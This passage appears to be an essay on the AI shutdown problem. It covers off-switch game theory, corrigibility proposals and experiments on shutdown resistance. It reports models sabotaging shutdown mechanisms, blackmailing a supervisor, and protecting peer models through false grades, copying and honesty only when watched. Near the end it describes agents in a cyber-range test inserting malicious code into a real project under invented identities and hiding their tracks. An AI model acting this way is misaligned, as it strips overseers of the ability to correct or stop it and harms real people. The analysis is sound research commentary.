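Suppose the plan is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and she knows whether the plan is good, she lets it continue when the plan is worth +10 and switches it off when the plan is worth −10. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot keeps its switch because doing so maximises expected utility.

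She may of course make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 as long as she errs less than 40% of the time. More generally, a robot that thinks its plan is good with probability q does better by waiting than by acting if her error rate e is less than 1 − q, the probability it gives to its plan being bad. A robot that is 99% sure of its plan will wait only if she errs less than 1% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

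The robot waits because it can learn something about the plan from her decision. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would be worth between 0 and 2, and the robot would have no reason to prefer waiting to acting.

Designers can't solve the problem by making robots as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this uncertainty reduces a robot's usefulness more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

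Later work changed the assumptions of the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the person's decision as a message about her preferences, and finds that if her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences. The formula gives the same answer. When q is 1, the robot would leave the switch working only if she erred less than 0% of the time, which is impossible.

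### When deferring stops paying

A robot that learns from the people it serves will usually become more certain about what they want, so it will have less reason to wait for their decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their game can learn about its objective only from the person's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable its off switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

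An AI system can have a reason to resist correction by a perfectly rational person if the two know different things. Suppose the system can see that a plan is safe, but the person cannot and would reasonably stop the plan. The system then does better for her by going ahead. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI system may have an incentive to disable its off switch in situations like this. An AI system can always defer to a rational person who knows everything it knows, but it never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant itself.

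*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises a more serious problem. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is the general framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to satisfy preferences that it has to infer. In the paper's example, there is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, which would make the robot maximise the wrong reward. The robot does not know that this error is possible. If this has happened, the robot correctly understands that the person wants it to shut down, but its faulty reward gives it no incentive to obey. People want an off switch mainly in case a machine's designers have made a mistake, and here the mistake removes the robot's reason to shut down when told. The paper compares this robot with one that is hard-coded to obey the shutdown instruction.

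### Making shutdown neither good nor bad

A machine that accepts shutdown only when it agrees with the person's judgement is less useful than one that always accepts it. In 2015 Nate Soares and three co-authors used the word "corrigible" for systems that let people correct them or switch them off, and that do not deceive or manipulate their operators. Soares's group looked for a way to modify any utility function so that a machine would accept shutdown but otherwise behave as before. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that Soares's group could achieve was a machine that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

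The machine that earns a point per step shows why indifference to shutdown is not enough. Its designer could compensate it for shutdown with exactly the reward it would have earned by running. If the compensation is much too low, the machine disables the switch, and if it is much too high, the machine tries to get switched off. If it is exactly right, the machine has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working, and would not give up even one point to repair it if it broke.

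Elliott Thornley, the philosopher who disputes the coherence theorems, has studied the shutdown problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes this as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button, do not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise do their tasks competently. Thornley has proved three theorems about why this is difficult. They show that agents satisfying conditions that look harmless will often try to influence whether someone presses the button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and that more patient agents will sacrifice more.

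Suppose a machine that writes reports has complete preferences, and considers a one-day run with 5 reports exactly as good as a two-day run with 8. If it could write 9 reports in two days, it would prefer the longer run, so it would have a reason to stop anyone from pressing its shutdown button after one day. If it could write only 7, it would have a reason to get somebody to press the button. It would leave the button alone only if it could write exactly 8.

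Thornley proposes giving up completeness. His agent has preferences between runs of the same length, but when two runs differ in length, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. For example, it prefers writing 9 reports in two days to writing 8 in two days, but has no preference between writing 5 in one day and writing either 8 or 9 in two.

Suppose that tampering with the switch makes shutdown less likely but still possible at any point. If the run ends after n steps, a machine that left the switch alone has earned n points, and one that spent its first step tampering has earned n − 1. Tampering therefore loses a point whatever the length of the run. An ordinary maximiser might accept this loss for a better chance of a long run, but Thornley's agent does not prefer long runs to short ones, so it has no reason to tamper. It also has no reason to give up points to get itself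 switched off.

Some critics expect a capable agent to fill the gaps in its preferences so that it doesn't lose out in a series of trades. Thornley replies that the agent can instead follow the policy that protected the owner of the Fabergé egg, which is never to choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. It is less clear that training would produce preferences with these gaps and leave the gaps in place. Thornley and his colleagues have trained small agents in grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer runs, but a system that works with people for days is a much harder case.

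The proposal also leaves some dangers in place. If tampering loses no points, the agent has no preference against it and might do it. It won't use a step to repair a broken switch, since that would lose a point whatever the length of the run. Within a run of any given length, it still tries to get as many points as it can, so it could do a lot of harm before someone presses the button. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* combines incomplete preferences with uncertainty about what people want, and with utilities that can rank some outcomes strictly above others, as in the "Safety First" condition.

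### Is resistance part of agency?

The robot in the off-switch game has a goal, compares the likely consequences of its actions and takes the best one. It is therefore both a maximiser and an agent under the two-part definition, yet it waits for permission. People can also defer to others and remain agents, as a climber does when she turns back because her guide tells her to.

Resistance can also occur without much agency. Two simple programs can each check every second whether the other is running and restart it if it isn't. An operator can't get rid of them by closing them one at a time, yet neither program needs a model of the operator or of shutdown. So resistance on its own is poor evidence of agency.

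*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) describes agency as robustly adapting one's behaviour in a range of general environments to achieve coherent goals. This account does not require an agent to defend those goals against change. Ward adds that a self-aware system might reflect on its goals and change them, whereas discussions of AI risk often assume that goals are fixed.

Resistance to correction is therefore better understood as a result of some goals in some circumstances. A system has a reason to resist if it cares about the distant future, expects to achieve less after being corrected, understands that people can correct it, and can prevent this without giving up too much. It must also believe that the correction would not do enough good to make up for what it expects to lose by being corrected. Experiments are needed to find out whether existing systems meet these conditions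 and resist as a result.

Expected-utility maximisation makes the conditions easier to meet, because a maximiser with a fixed goal must assign a value to being corrected, and that value will rarely be exactly zero. Clark observes that his argument doesn't apply to Thornley's proposal, which rejects the assumption that a single number can represent the agent's preferences. Thornley's machine could be an agent even though no reward expresses its preferences, like the judge who cannot rank justice against mercy.

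## What do experiments on AI shutdown show?

A machine with work to finish has a reason to avoid being shut down, because shutdown would stop it from finishing. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, began testing whether language models would obstruct their own shutdown for this reason, and some did. In 2026 other researchers found that models also obstruct the shutdown of other models, which is harder to explain as the pursuit of a task or of reward.

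### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Palisade gave each model access to a computer and had it request easy maths problems from a list, one at a time. Partway through, the model received a notice that its next request would shut the machine down. Palisade counted the model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and then answered more problems.

In the initial tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, according to Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025). Palisade then added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Three OpenAI models still sabotaged the mechanism in some runs, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

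Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade later tested thirteen models. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable ones, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. A line in the user's message telling the model to comply reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when the message added that it should comply even at the expense of its task, and to 2% only when the message said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

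The position of the instruction to allow shutdown also mattered. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* reports that Grok 4's resistance rose from 92.6% with no instruction to 97% when the instruction was in the system prompt, which holds developers' instructions and comes before the user's message. An obedient model should have resisted less, because models are supposed to give the system prompt more weight than the user's message. Perhaps Grok 4 gave more weight to the user's later request to solve the problems.

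Thorstad concludes that the problem is largely with Grok 4, and that results from the other twelve models may even be evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. That is fair when models are instructed to allow shutdown, but without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted about nine times in ten.

### Which instruction comes first?

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, offer conflicting instructions as a simpler explanation than a wish to survive. They read the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote when the shutdown notice arrived. The user had asked for the answers to all the problems, which the model could not submit if it shut down, and its reasoning often failed to settle which instruction took priority.

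They rebuilt Palisade's test with a stricter measure. Gemini complied only if it requested the next problem immediately, so even pausing to save its work counted against it. They ran each version 1,000 times:

- With no advance warning of the shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of runs.
- When the user's message warned that a shutdown notice might come and told Gemini to comply, it did so in 84%.
- When the message also made clear that shutdown took precedence over the maths, and that complying meant requesting the next problem, it complied in 100%.
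- When the message added that a newer model would replace Gemini, which would be wiped, it still complied in 100%.
- When the shutdown instruction came only after Gemini had handed in its answers, it complied in 100%, even without the clearer wording.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. (A perfect record doesn't rule out rare exceptions. A model that resisted in 0.3% of cases would have about a one in twenty chance of showing no resistance in 1,000 runs.)

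Gemini also raised the possibility that the notice was a trick and part of the real challenge. Without a warning, it did so in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. With a warning, it failed less often, but it raised this possibility in 89% of the failures. One of the researchers compares the situation to an escape room. If you find the key to the next door and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early, you may well assume the announcement is part of the puzzle.

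Palisade had meanwhile tried clearer instructions of its own and found that removing the ambiguity reduces resistance but "often does not eliminate it", as quoted in Futurism's *Go Out Swinging*. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then tried Palisade's wording in their own test and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. They take this as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording, which would be odd if the models had a strong drive to survive. They accept that a mild preference for survival could remain, and that their wording might fail elsewhere. *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, leaves open whether higher stakes, or a shutdown that looks like a fault, could bring the resistance back even with unambiguous instructions.

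### Threats of replacement

Other experiments tested whether models would use blackmail to avoid being shut down. In 2025, according to Lawfare, Anthropic's researchers put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email, usually with a harmless goal such as promoting American manufacturing. In one scenario, the emails revealed that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model could resist by threatening to expose him. News Ghana reports that Claude Opus 4 made such threats in about 84% of runs of a similar test.

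Most of the models still used blackmail when the researchers gave them no explicit goal and said that the replacement would have the same aims. This is better evidence for a survival drive than anything in the maths test, because the models had no assigned task to protect. But Anthropic did not settle on that explanation. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it, and others distrusted the emails. According to *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, explicit safety warnings did not end the blackmail either.

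Google DeepMind's researchers returned to the subject in March 2026 and found that earlier results of this kind depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*. Without such language, which they say businesses almost never use, scheming for self-preservation fell almost to zero. The two companies' findings are hard to reconcile, but both companies tested models in a staged crisis, and small changes to the scenario had large effects.

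### Models that protect other models

Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues at the University of California tested seven models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, in a fictional company. Each model had a routine job in which following its instructions would lead to another model's shutdown. In one scenario, it had to grade the other model's financial results for a year. The accounts showed steady losses, so the company's rules required a C, which would trigger the shutdown. Nobody asked the model to prevent the shutdown, and Song told Kahn that the prompts didn't stress the importance of any goal.

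The researchers counted four behaviours as protection: giving false grades, disabling the shutdown mechanism, behaving honestly only when watched, and copying the other model to safety. All seven models protected their peers to some degree. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of runs when company records showed that the two models had worked well together. Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model to safety in up to 97% of runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the job openly, calling the shutdown unethical and asking for an appeals process. Models were less protective of peers that had been uncooperative but still protected some of them.

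Models also treated their own shutdown differently when a peer was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 1% of runs alone and 31% of runs with a peer.

*Peer preservation in LLMs* later repeated the experiment with five of the models, running each combination of model, scenario and peer at least 50 times. In most scenarios, a model again protected its peer more when the two had worked together better. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, but some of those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it re-ran Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had altered the model, so the figure of 99.7% is a poor guide to how that model behaves now.

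The replication also replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose his job if he scored low. Across four models, protection of the employee did not differ significantly from protection of an AI, so loyalty among machines is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic's tests of several agents in a shared workspace also suggest this. *When AI agents clash* describes an experiment in which three Claude agents had incompatible instructions for one software project, and the researchers warn that such arrangements can end in sabotage.

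Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart and colleagues there and at Oxford ran a larger study of groups of agents. They told the agents only to look around their environment, so that no unfinished task could explain any resistance. Agents sabotaged the shutdown of another agent in 38.3% of runs across 17 models, compared with 8.4% in control runs, according to etailment's *KI-Agenten sabotieren Abschaltung in 38,3 Prozent der Versuche* (2026). The Bulgarian news site Actualno adds in *ИИ иска право на самозащита* that some agents spoke of a right to self-defence and one called the shutdown attempted murder.

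Several changes affected the rate:

- It rose when more agents took part and when the shutdown seemed more final.
- It fell when the agent facing shutdown was a stranger.
- An explicit ban on interfering reduced it but did not bring it to zero.
- Presenting shutdown as routine reduced it considerably.
- Giving the agents an unrelated task almost eliminated it, but it rose again if the task itself triggered the shutdown.

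### Five explanations

People have proposed at least five explanations for these results, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | Resistance should appear when | Resistance should stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | Shutdown would leave a task undone | The task is finished, or there is none |
| A habit from training | Shutdown resembles obstacles that the model learned to get round | The situation is unlike those in training |
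| Ambiguous instructions | The model has to guess which instruction comes first | The order of priority is clear |
| Imitation of stories | The scene resembles fiction about threatened machines | Shutdown seems ordinary |
| A drive to survive | The model's own existence is at stake, with or without a task | Only a stronger motive outweighs it |

The results of the maths tests are consistent with models resisting shutdown in order to finish the task. Models often resisted while problems remained, but did not resist when the shutdown came after the answers. Instructions also affected resistance, but this is compatible with both explanations. In a discussion of Rajamanoharan and Nanda's work, one critic argues that a model may recognise that staying on helps it finish, yet give more weight to an explicit order. Clearer instructions would then outweigh the instrumental reasoning without removing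 it.

One of the researchers answers by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental reasoning. A model may protect the task it has just been given, or it may have learned in training to preserve itself whatever the task. He thinks the maths test gives evidence only of the first kind, which a developer can control by stating the priorities. The critic replies that the distinction matters little, because a model could work out in each new task that staying on is useful. They disagree mainly about whether general instructions, such as "the user's wishes come first", would cover situations nobody foresaw. The maths test can't settle that, because the instructions that worked best mentioned shutdown explicitly.

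Ambiguity explains Gemini's behaviour well, but Grok 4's less well. Grok 4 still resisted shutdown in 67% of runs after the user had said to allow it even if that interfered with the task. Ambiguity is also a weak explanation of why models protect each other, because they usually noticed that they were disobeying. In the replication, a language model classified the written reasoning of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 in the runs where it misbehaved. In 99% of those runs, Kimi had noticed that it was going against its instructions and gave a reason for doing so, though its stated reasons may not be its real ones. Most of the reasoning of Kimi K3, the newest model in the replication, showed the same pattern.

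Habit is harder to test as an explanation. A model rewarded for solving thousands of problems could learn to get round whatever stops it, without any preference about being switched off. This would explain why o3 treated the shutdown like any other obstacle. It does not easily explain the behaviour of the agents in the Stuttgart and Oxford study, which had no problem to solve. The replication also followed OLMo-3-7B, a small model with published training checkpoints, through three stages of training. The rates of the four kinds of protection added up to 16.3 percentage points after the first stage, in which the model learned from example answers, and 15.1 at the end. The model therefore already protected peers before the later training, which mostly changed how it did so. It copied the other model less often, and was more often honest only when observed. One small model can't show what happens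 in large ones, but this result suggests that the habit of pursuing rewarded tasks is not necessary for the behaviour.

Potter and her colleagues also consider whether safety training taught the models to avoid harm and they now apply that lesson too widely, to software as well as people. The models' similar treatment of human employees fits this explanation, as does Claude Haiku's request for an appeals process, which a considerate colleague might ask for on someone's behalf.

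The imitation explanation fits the talk of murder and self-defence, and it correctly predicts that agents will interfere less when shutdown seems routine. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes the suggestion that apparent loyalty is statistical mimicry of how people behave. But stories contain both obedient and rebellious machines, so imitation can fit almost any result unless someone specifies in advance which story the model will follow. Imitation is also compatible with the other explanations, because a model that picked up a concern for survival from stories could still act on it.

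A survival drive is the explanation that the maths tests support least. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini accepted shutdown once they had finished, and they accepted permanent replacement when the instructions were clear. Gemini 3 Pro almost never protected itself when alone. However, some models used blackmail without an assigned goal, which does suggest a survival drive. So does the finding, reported in TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, that Palisade's models resisted more when they read that they would never run again. That finding is ambiguous in the maths test, because a model that never runs again also never finishes the problems. Permanent shutdown also had an effect in the Stuttgart and Oxford study, where the agents had nothing to finish. Concern for the other agent, or a sense that such a scene calls for drama, explains that effect better than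 a task does.

However, those agents almost stopped interfering when they were given an unrelated task. If they had a goal of protecting each other, it was weak enough for other work to displace it.

No single explanation covers all the results, and different models may behave similarly for different reasons. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* quotes Palisade's view that survival behaviour and ambiguity "can't be the whole explanation".

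### Another model's shutdown costs nothing

A system that only maximises its own reward has no obvious reason to protect another system. If the machine that earns one point per step used its first step to save a second machine from shutdown, it would lose exactly one point, whatever its discount factor, and gain nothing.

That changes if the second machine is useful. If its help is worth an extra b points per step, saving it pays when

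γ(1 + b) > 1

With a discount factor of 0.9, the help has to be worth more than about 0.11 points per step. Self-interest could therefore explain why models protect good partners more than bad ones. But a purely self-interested model would abandon partners who are no help at all, and all seven models gave uncooperative peers some protection. Self-interest also doesn't explain why agents with no task, and so nothing to earn, protected each other. A reward can be written for any behaviour, so writing one that gives a point for every surviving peer wouldn't explain the protection either.

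The training reading is easier to reconcile with these results. Developers often reward models for being considerate, and a model could become considerate towards other models too, without expecting a reward. Its training with reward would then help explain why it protects a peer, even though doing so does not maximise its reward.

### Resistance and agency

The best evidence of agency in these experiments is that Gemini resisted when shutdown would have interfered with the maths and complied when it wouldn't. Its behaviour depended on what shutdown would do to the task, much as a mouse shows that it wants cheese by changing direction when the cheese moves. Several models also found ways of obstructing shutdown that nobody had suggested to them, which a thermostat could not do.

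A single instruction reduced GPT-5's resistance to shutdown from about nine runs in ten to none without making the model less able to pursue a goal, so the rate of resistance does not measure how much of an agent a model is.

The experiments also can't show whose goal a model is pursuing. The maths problems came from the user, and the wish to protect a colleague may have come from company records that the researchers wrote. To find out whether a model has its own goal, researchers would have to see the same goal recur in many unrelated settings, including ones where nothing in the text suggests it. The experiments don't test whether models aim at reward either, because nobody was training the models during the tests, so they got no reward for resisting or complying.

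## Does reward maximisation pick out the dangerous AI systems?

Regulators and companies cannot run every experiment on every model, so they need a way to decide in advance which AI systems need special controls. Using reward maximisation as the criterion may flag harmless systems or miss dangerous ones. It is still attractive because it is simple to state and there is an argument for why systems that meet it might be dangerous.

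Suppose an inspector has 10,000 systems to check, and 20 of them could do serious harm. On the behavioural reading, every system maximises some reward, so she flags all 10,000. A flagged system then has a 0.2% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the inspection. A better criterion might flag 18 of the 20 dangerous systems and 100 of the others, which would raise that chance to 18/118, or about 15%. This criterion would still be bad if the two dangerous systems it missed were the worst ones.

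The training reading does not count the thermostat or Deep Blue as dangerous, because engineers wrote Deep Blue's search by hand and the thermostat was not trained on rewards either. But it wrongly includes AlphaZero, which learned from rewards but can only move pieces on a board. It also includes nearly every chatbot, so it doesn't help compare language models.

The motivational reading also wrongly flags AlphaZero as dangerous, since AlphaZero chooses moves it predicts will lead to a win. But nobody has shown that any language model on the market aims at reward, so a test that required proof would flag none of them.

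### Harm without a maximiser

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. Only misalignment, where a system pursues something other than what people wanted, depends on the system's own goals.

People can misuse an AI system even if it has no goals. A model that answers one question and stops can tell a poisoner how to make a toxin. The harmful goal is the poisoner's, so an examination of the model's goals would find nothing wrong.

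Grey and Segerie point out that systemic risks can arise without any single AI system behaving badly. For example, a program that screens job applicants might wrongly reject 5% of the good ones. If ten employers use ten different programs with this error rate, and the errors are independent, they will almost never all reject the same good applicant. If they all use the same program, they will all reject the same 5% of good applicants, even though that program is no less accurate than the others.

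A model can also do harm while playing a part. If it sends a real threat because the scene resembles a thriller, the recipient is just as badly off as if the model had a lasting goal. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that even an AI that only imitates human goals could become dangerous, because it can run many copies of itself in parallel and exchange information faster than people can.

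Groups of programs can produce results that none of them was designed to produce. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price a textbook on fly biology. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out that one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Each round of adjustments therefore raised both prices by about 27%, until the book cost more than $23 million. An inspector who tested the programs separately would have found a sensible pricing rule in each.

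A supporter of the criterion could reply that it was only meant as a sign of machines escaping their operators' control, and that unfair hiring and poisoners need other remedies. This reply is fair for those two cases but weaker for role-play and groups, because an agent that plays a rebellious machine with real tools is out of control while it plays the part.

### What counts as an AI system in law

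The European Union's AI Act shows that a broad definition does little to distinguish dangerous AI systems from others. Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and, "for explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. These outputs include predictions, content, recommendations and decisions.

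This is close to the two-part definition of an agent, but both parts require less. The objective can be implicit, and the system does not have to act, as long as its output can influence something. A spam filter, a program that reads X-rays and an agent that can break into computers all qualify.

The Act's definition excludes systems mainly through the word "infers". The preamble leaves out software that only executes rules written by people, such as the software in an ordinary thermostat. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines also leave out a chess program that searches ahead and judges positions by hand-written rules, but the definition still covers AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions. This distinction makes sense for a law about AI, but it is unrelated to how dangerous a system is.

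The breadth is deliberate, because Article 3 only settles which products the law covers. The Act then sorts them mainly by use. It bans some practices and imposes strict duties on systems for purposes such as hiring, lending and marking exams. It sorts general-purpose models by scale, presuming that a model carries risks to the whole EU market if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An official could apply all these rules without determining a system's goals.

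Policy documents about AI agents use narrower criteria. In January 2026 the US standards institute NIST asked for advice on securing AI agents, which it described as systems that plan and take autonomous actions affecting the real world. In a framework published the same month, Singapore's government asks companies to limit which tools and data an agent can reach and how much it may do on its own. The AI Agent Index, a public catalogue by academic researchers, covers 30 products in its 2025 edition. Its criteria are autonomy, goals that take several steps, direct interaction with an environment, and enough generality to handle loosely worded requests.

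These criteria don't flag a thermostat, a chess program or a model that answers a single question. They flag both an agent that books meetings and one that finds security flaws in banking software, and give no reason to worry more about the second.

### Criteria made for danger

Several researchers have tried to describe the dangerous systems directly. In a 2021 report on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on systems with three properties. The first is advanced capability, meaning that the system outperforms the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as research, engineering, persuasion or military strategy. The second is agentic planning, meaning that it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. The third is strategic awareness, meaning that its model represents fairly accurately what it would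 gain by acquiring and keeping power. AlphaZero plans very well but has no strategic awareness, because its model contains only the board.

Carlsmith uses the three properties only to identify the systems worth worrying about, not to predict that they will do harm. His argument for catastrophe also requires that building such systems safely be much harder than building unsafe ones that still look worth deploying. Some of those unsafe systems must then seek power and do enormous damage, and the damage must grow until humanity permanently loses control. In 2021 he gave these further steps probabilities of 40%, 65% and 40%, each assuming the earlier ones had happened, which multiply to about 10%. He later became more pessimistic.

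Alan Chan and colleagues consider a wider range of systems in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). They treat a system as more agentic the less its designers specify how to reach the goal, the more it affects the world without a person in between, the more it acts as if pursuing a goal, and the further ahead it plans. They are concerned with slow, widespread harms as well as sudden ones, so their concerns can include a recommender system that falls far short of Carlsmith's threshold. They also insist that calling a system agentic does not excuse the people who built it.

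Bengio and colleagues trace the danger to a combination of intelligence, affordances (the actions open to a system) and goal-directedness. Developers can reduce intelligence by confining a system's knowledge to one field, affordances by restricting what it can do, and goal-directedness by making it plan only a short way ahead. They can also have a second AI check the system's actions. Much of the paper is a plan for Scientist AI, a system that people could trust to do this checking.

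Scientist AI would combine a world model, which generates theories that might explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The training objective does not depend on interaction with the real world and has a single best solution, so Bengio and colleagues expect extra computing power to make the system both safer and more accurate. However, a forecast can change what it forecasts, as when a prediction about an election influences voters. To prevent the system from steering events this way, its users would have it answer as though it did not exist or had no effect on the world.

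Its users could ask it for help with research, including research on safer AI. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm and block the action if that probability is too high. The limit has to be very low for agents that work for a long time. If a guardrail lets through 500 actions, each with an independent 1% chance of harm, the chance of at least one harmful action is over 99%. To keep that chance below about 1%, it would have to block any action with more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of harm.

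One objection is that people can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask it which action would be most likely to make a company rich, then carry out each answer. The combined system would have a goal even though the predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues propose having a second AI block predictions that would influence the world in unethical ways, but whoever controls the predictor can remove that block.

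Gwern argued in 2016 that companies will build agents anyway, because agents are more useful to customers than systems that only answer questions and can learn faster by choosing their own experiments. The guardrail proposal partly answers this objection, since it assumes that agents will exist. Bengio and colleagues also argue that a system can design good experiments from its probabilities alone, without being an agent. Whether it would design them as well as an agent is an empirical question, and their paper is a research plan that reports no results.

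Bengio also joined Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell in a 2024 proposal in the journal *Science* to regulate long-term planning agents. Such an agent is an algorithm that produces plans and ranks them by how well it predicts they will serve a given goal over a long period. The five want governments to forbid developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind and to control the resources needed to build them.

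They do not think tests can replace such a ban, because a capable agent could recognise a test and behave well until it is over, or fail to recognise it and do real damage during the test. Something close to the second possibility happened two years later in a British government laboratory.

### Ten runs out of 122

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data, called a flag, in a hacking exercise on a simulated network, or cyber range. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two ranges. AISI had left the agents' internet access open so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block hacking.

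On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped every run within an hour. When they went through the records, they found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent real people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run its code. The maintainer refused to accept the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

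AISI ran the agents separately, but one left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts. An inspector who examined one run at a time could have missed this.

According to AISI, the agents did all this to complete the task. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the prompt made the agent believe that no solution existed within the rules. But in some runs the agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed to succeed within them. AISI had also never told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

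The seven models took unsanctioned actions at very different rates. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that nine of the ten runs with such actions involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. AISI ran that model 43 times, so it took unsanctioned actions in about 21% of its runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one run of 35, or about 3%. The other five models never did in their 44 combined runs, but this is only limited reassurance. If each had a 6% chance of taking unsanctioned actions in any given run, there would still be about a one in fifteen chance of seeing none in 44 runs.

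### Would an inspector have flagged Mythos 5?

The table applies each criterion to what the inspector could have known if she had considered Mythos 5 in early July, with access to AISI's planned set-up. Some of the verdicts are open to dispute because the criteria were not written for this case.

| Criterion | Flags Mythos 5 beforehand? | Information needed | What else it flags |
|---|---|---|---|
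| Two-part definition, or Article 3 of the EU AI Act | Yes | A description of the product | Spam filters and recommenders |
| AI Agent Index | Yes, once connected to tools | A list of its tools and permissions | All seven models in the exercise |
| Carlsmith | Partly; it plans, but its strategic awareness is uncertain | Tests in many fields, and evidence of what it understands about power | Few systems so far |
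| Chan and colleagues | Yes | The task instructions and network settings | Any agent with an open-ended task and direct access |
| Bengio and colleagues | Yes | Ability tests, network settings and a measure of goal-directedness | Other capable agents in the same set-up |
| Cohen, Kolt and co-authors | Unclear; depends on what counts as long-term | Records of how the developer trained it | Capable agents trained for distant results |
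| Hacking ability | Yes | Results of hacking tests | Equally able models that keep to the rules |
| Behaviour tests before release | No | A test with an impossible task and signs of a real internet | Unknown |

Most of the criteria would have flagged a danger, but several would have flagged it in all seven models. AISI gave every model the same goal, and all of them had the same access to the open internet. So a criterion that depends on having a goal and the means to act cannot explain why one model misbehaved in a fifth of its runs and five others in none. Differences in ability may explain part of it, since a weak model might not get far enough in the task to invent colleagues for a maintainer.

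The information that Cohen, Kolt and their co-authors want is the hardest for outsiders to get, because only the developer knows what it rewarded and over how long. Mythos 5 also shows that the boundary of their category can be unclear, since a run of many hours is long for a program but short to someone worried about machines that plan a year ahead.

Anthropic recognised the danger from Mythos 5's abilities. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the company had restricted the model to selected cybersecurity partners. Restricting access guards against misuse, but the people using the model in this case were trusted testers at AISI who had no wish to attack anyone.

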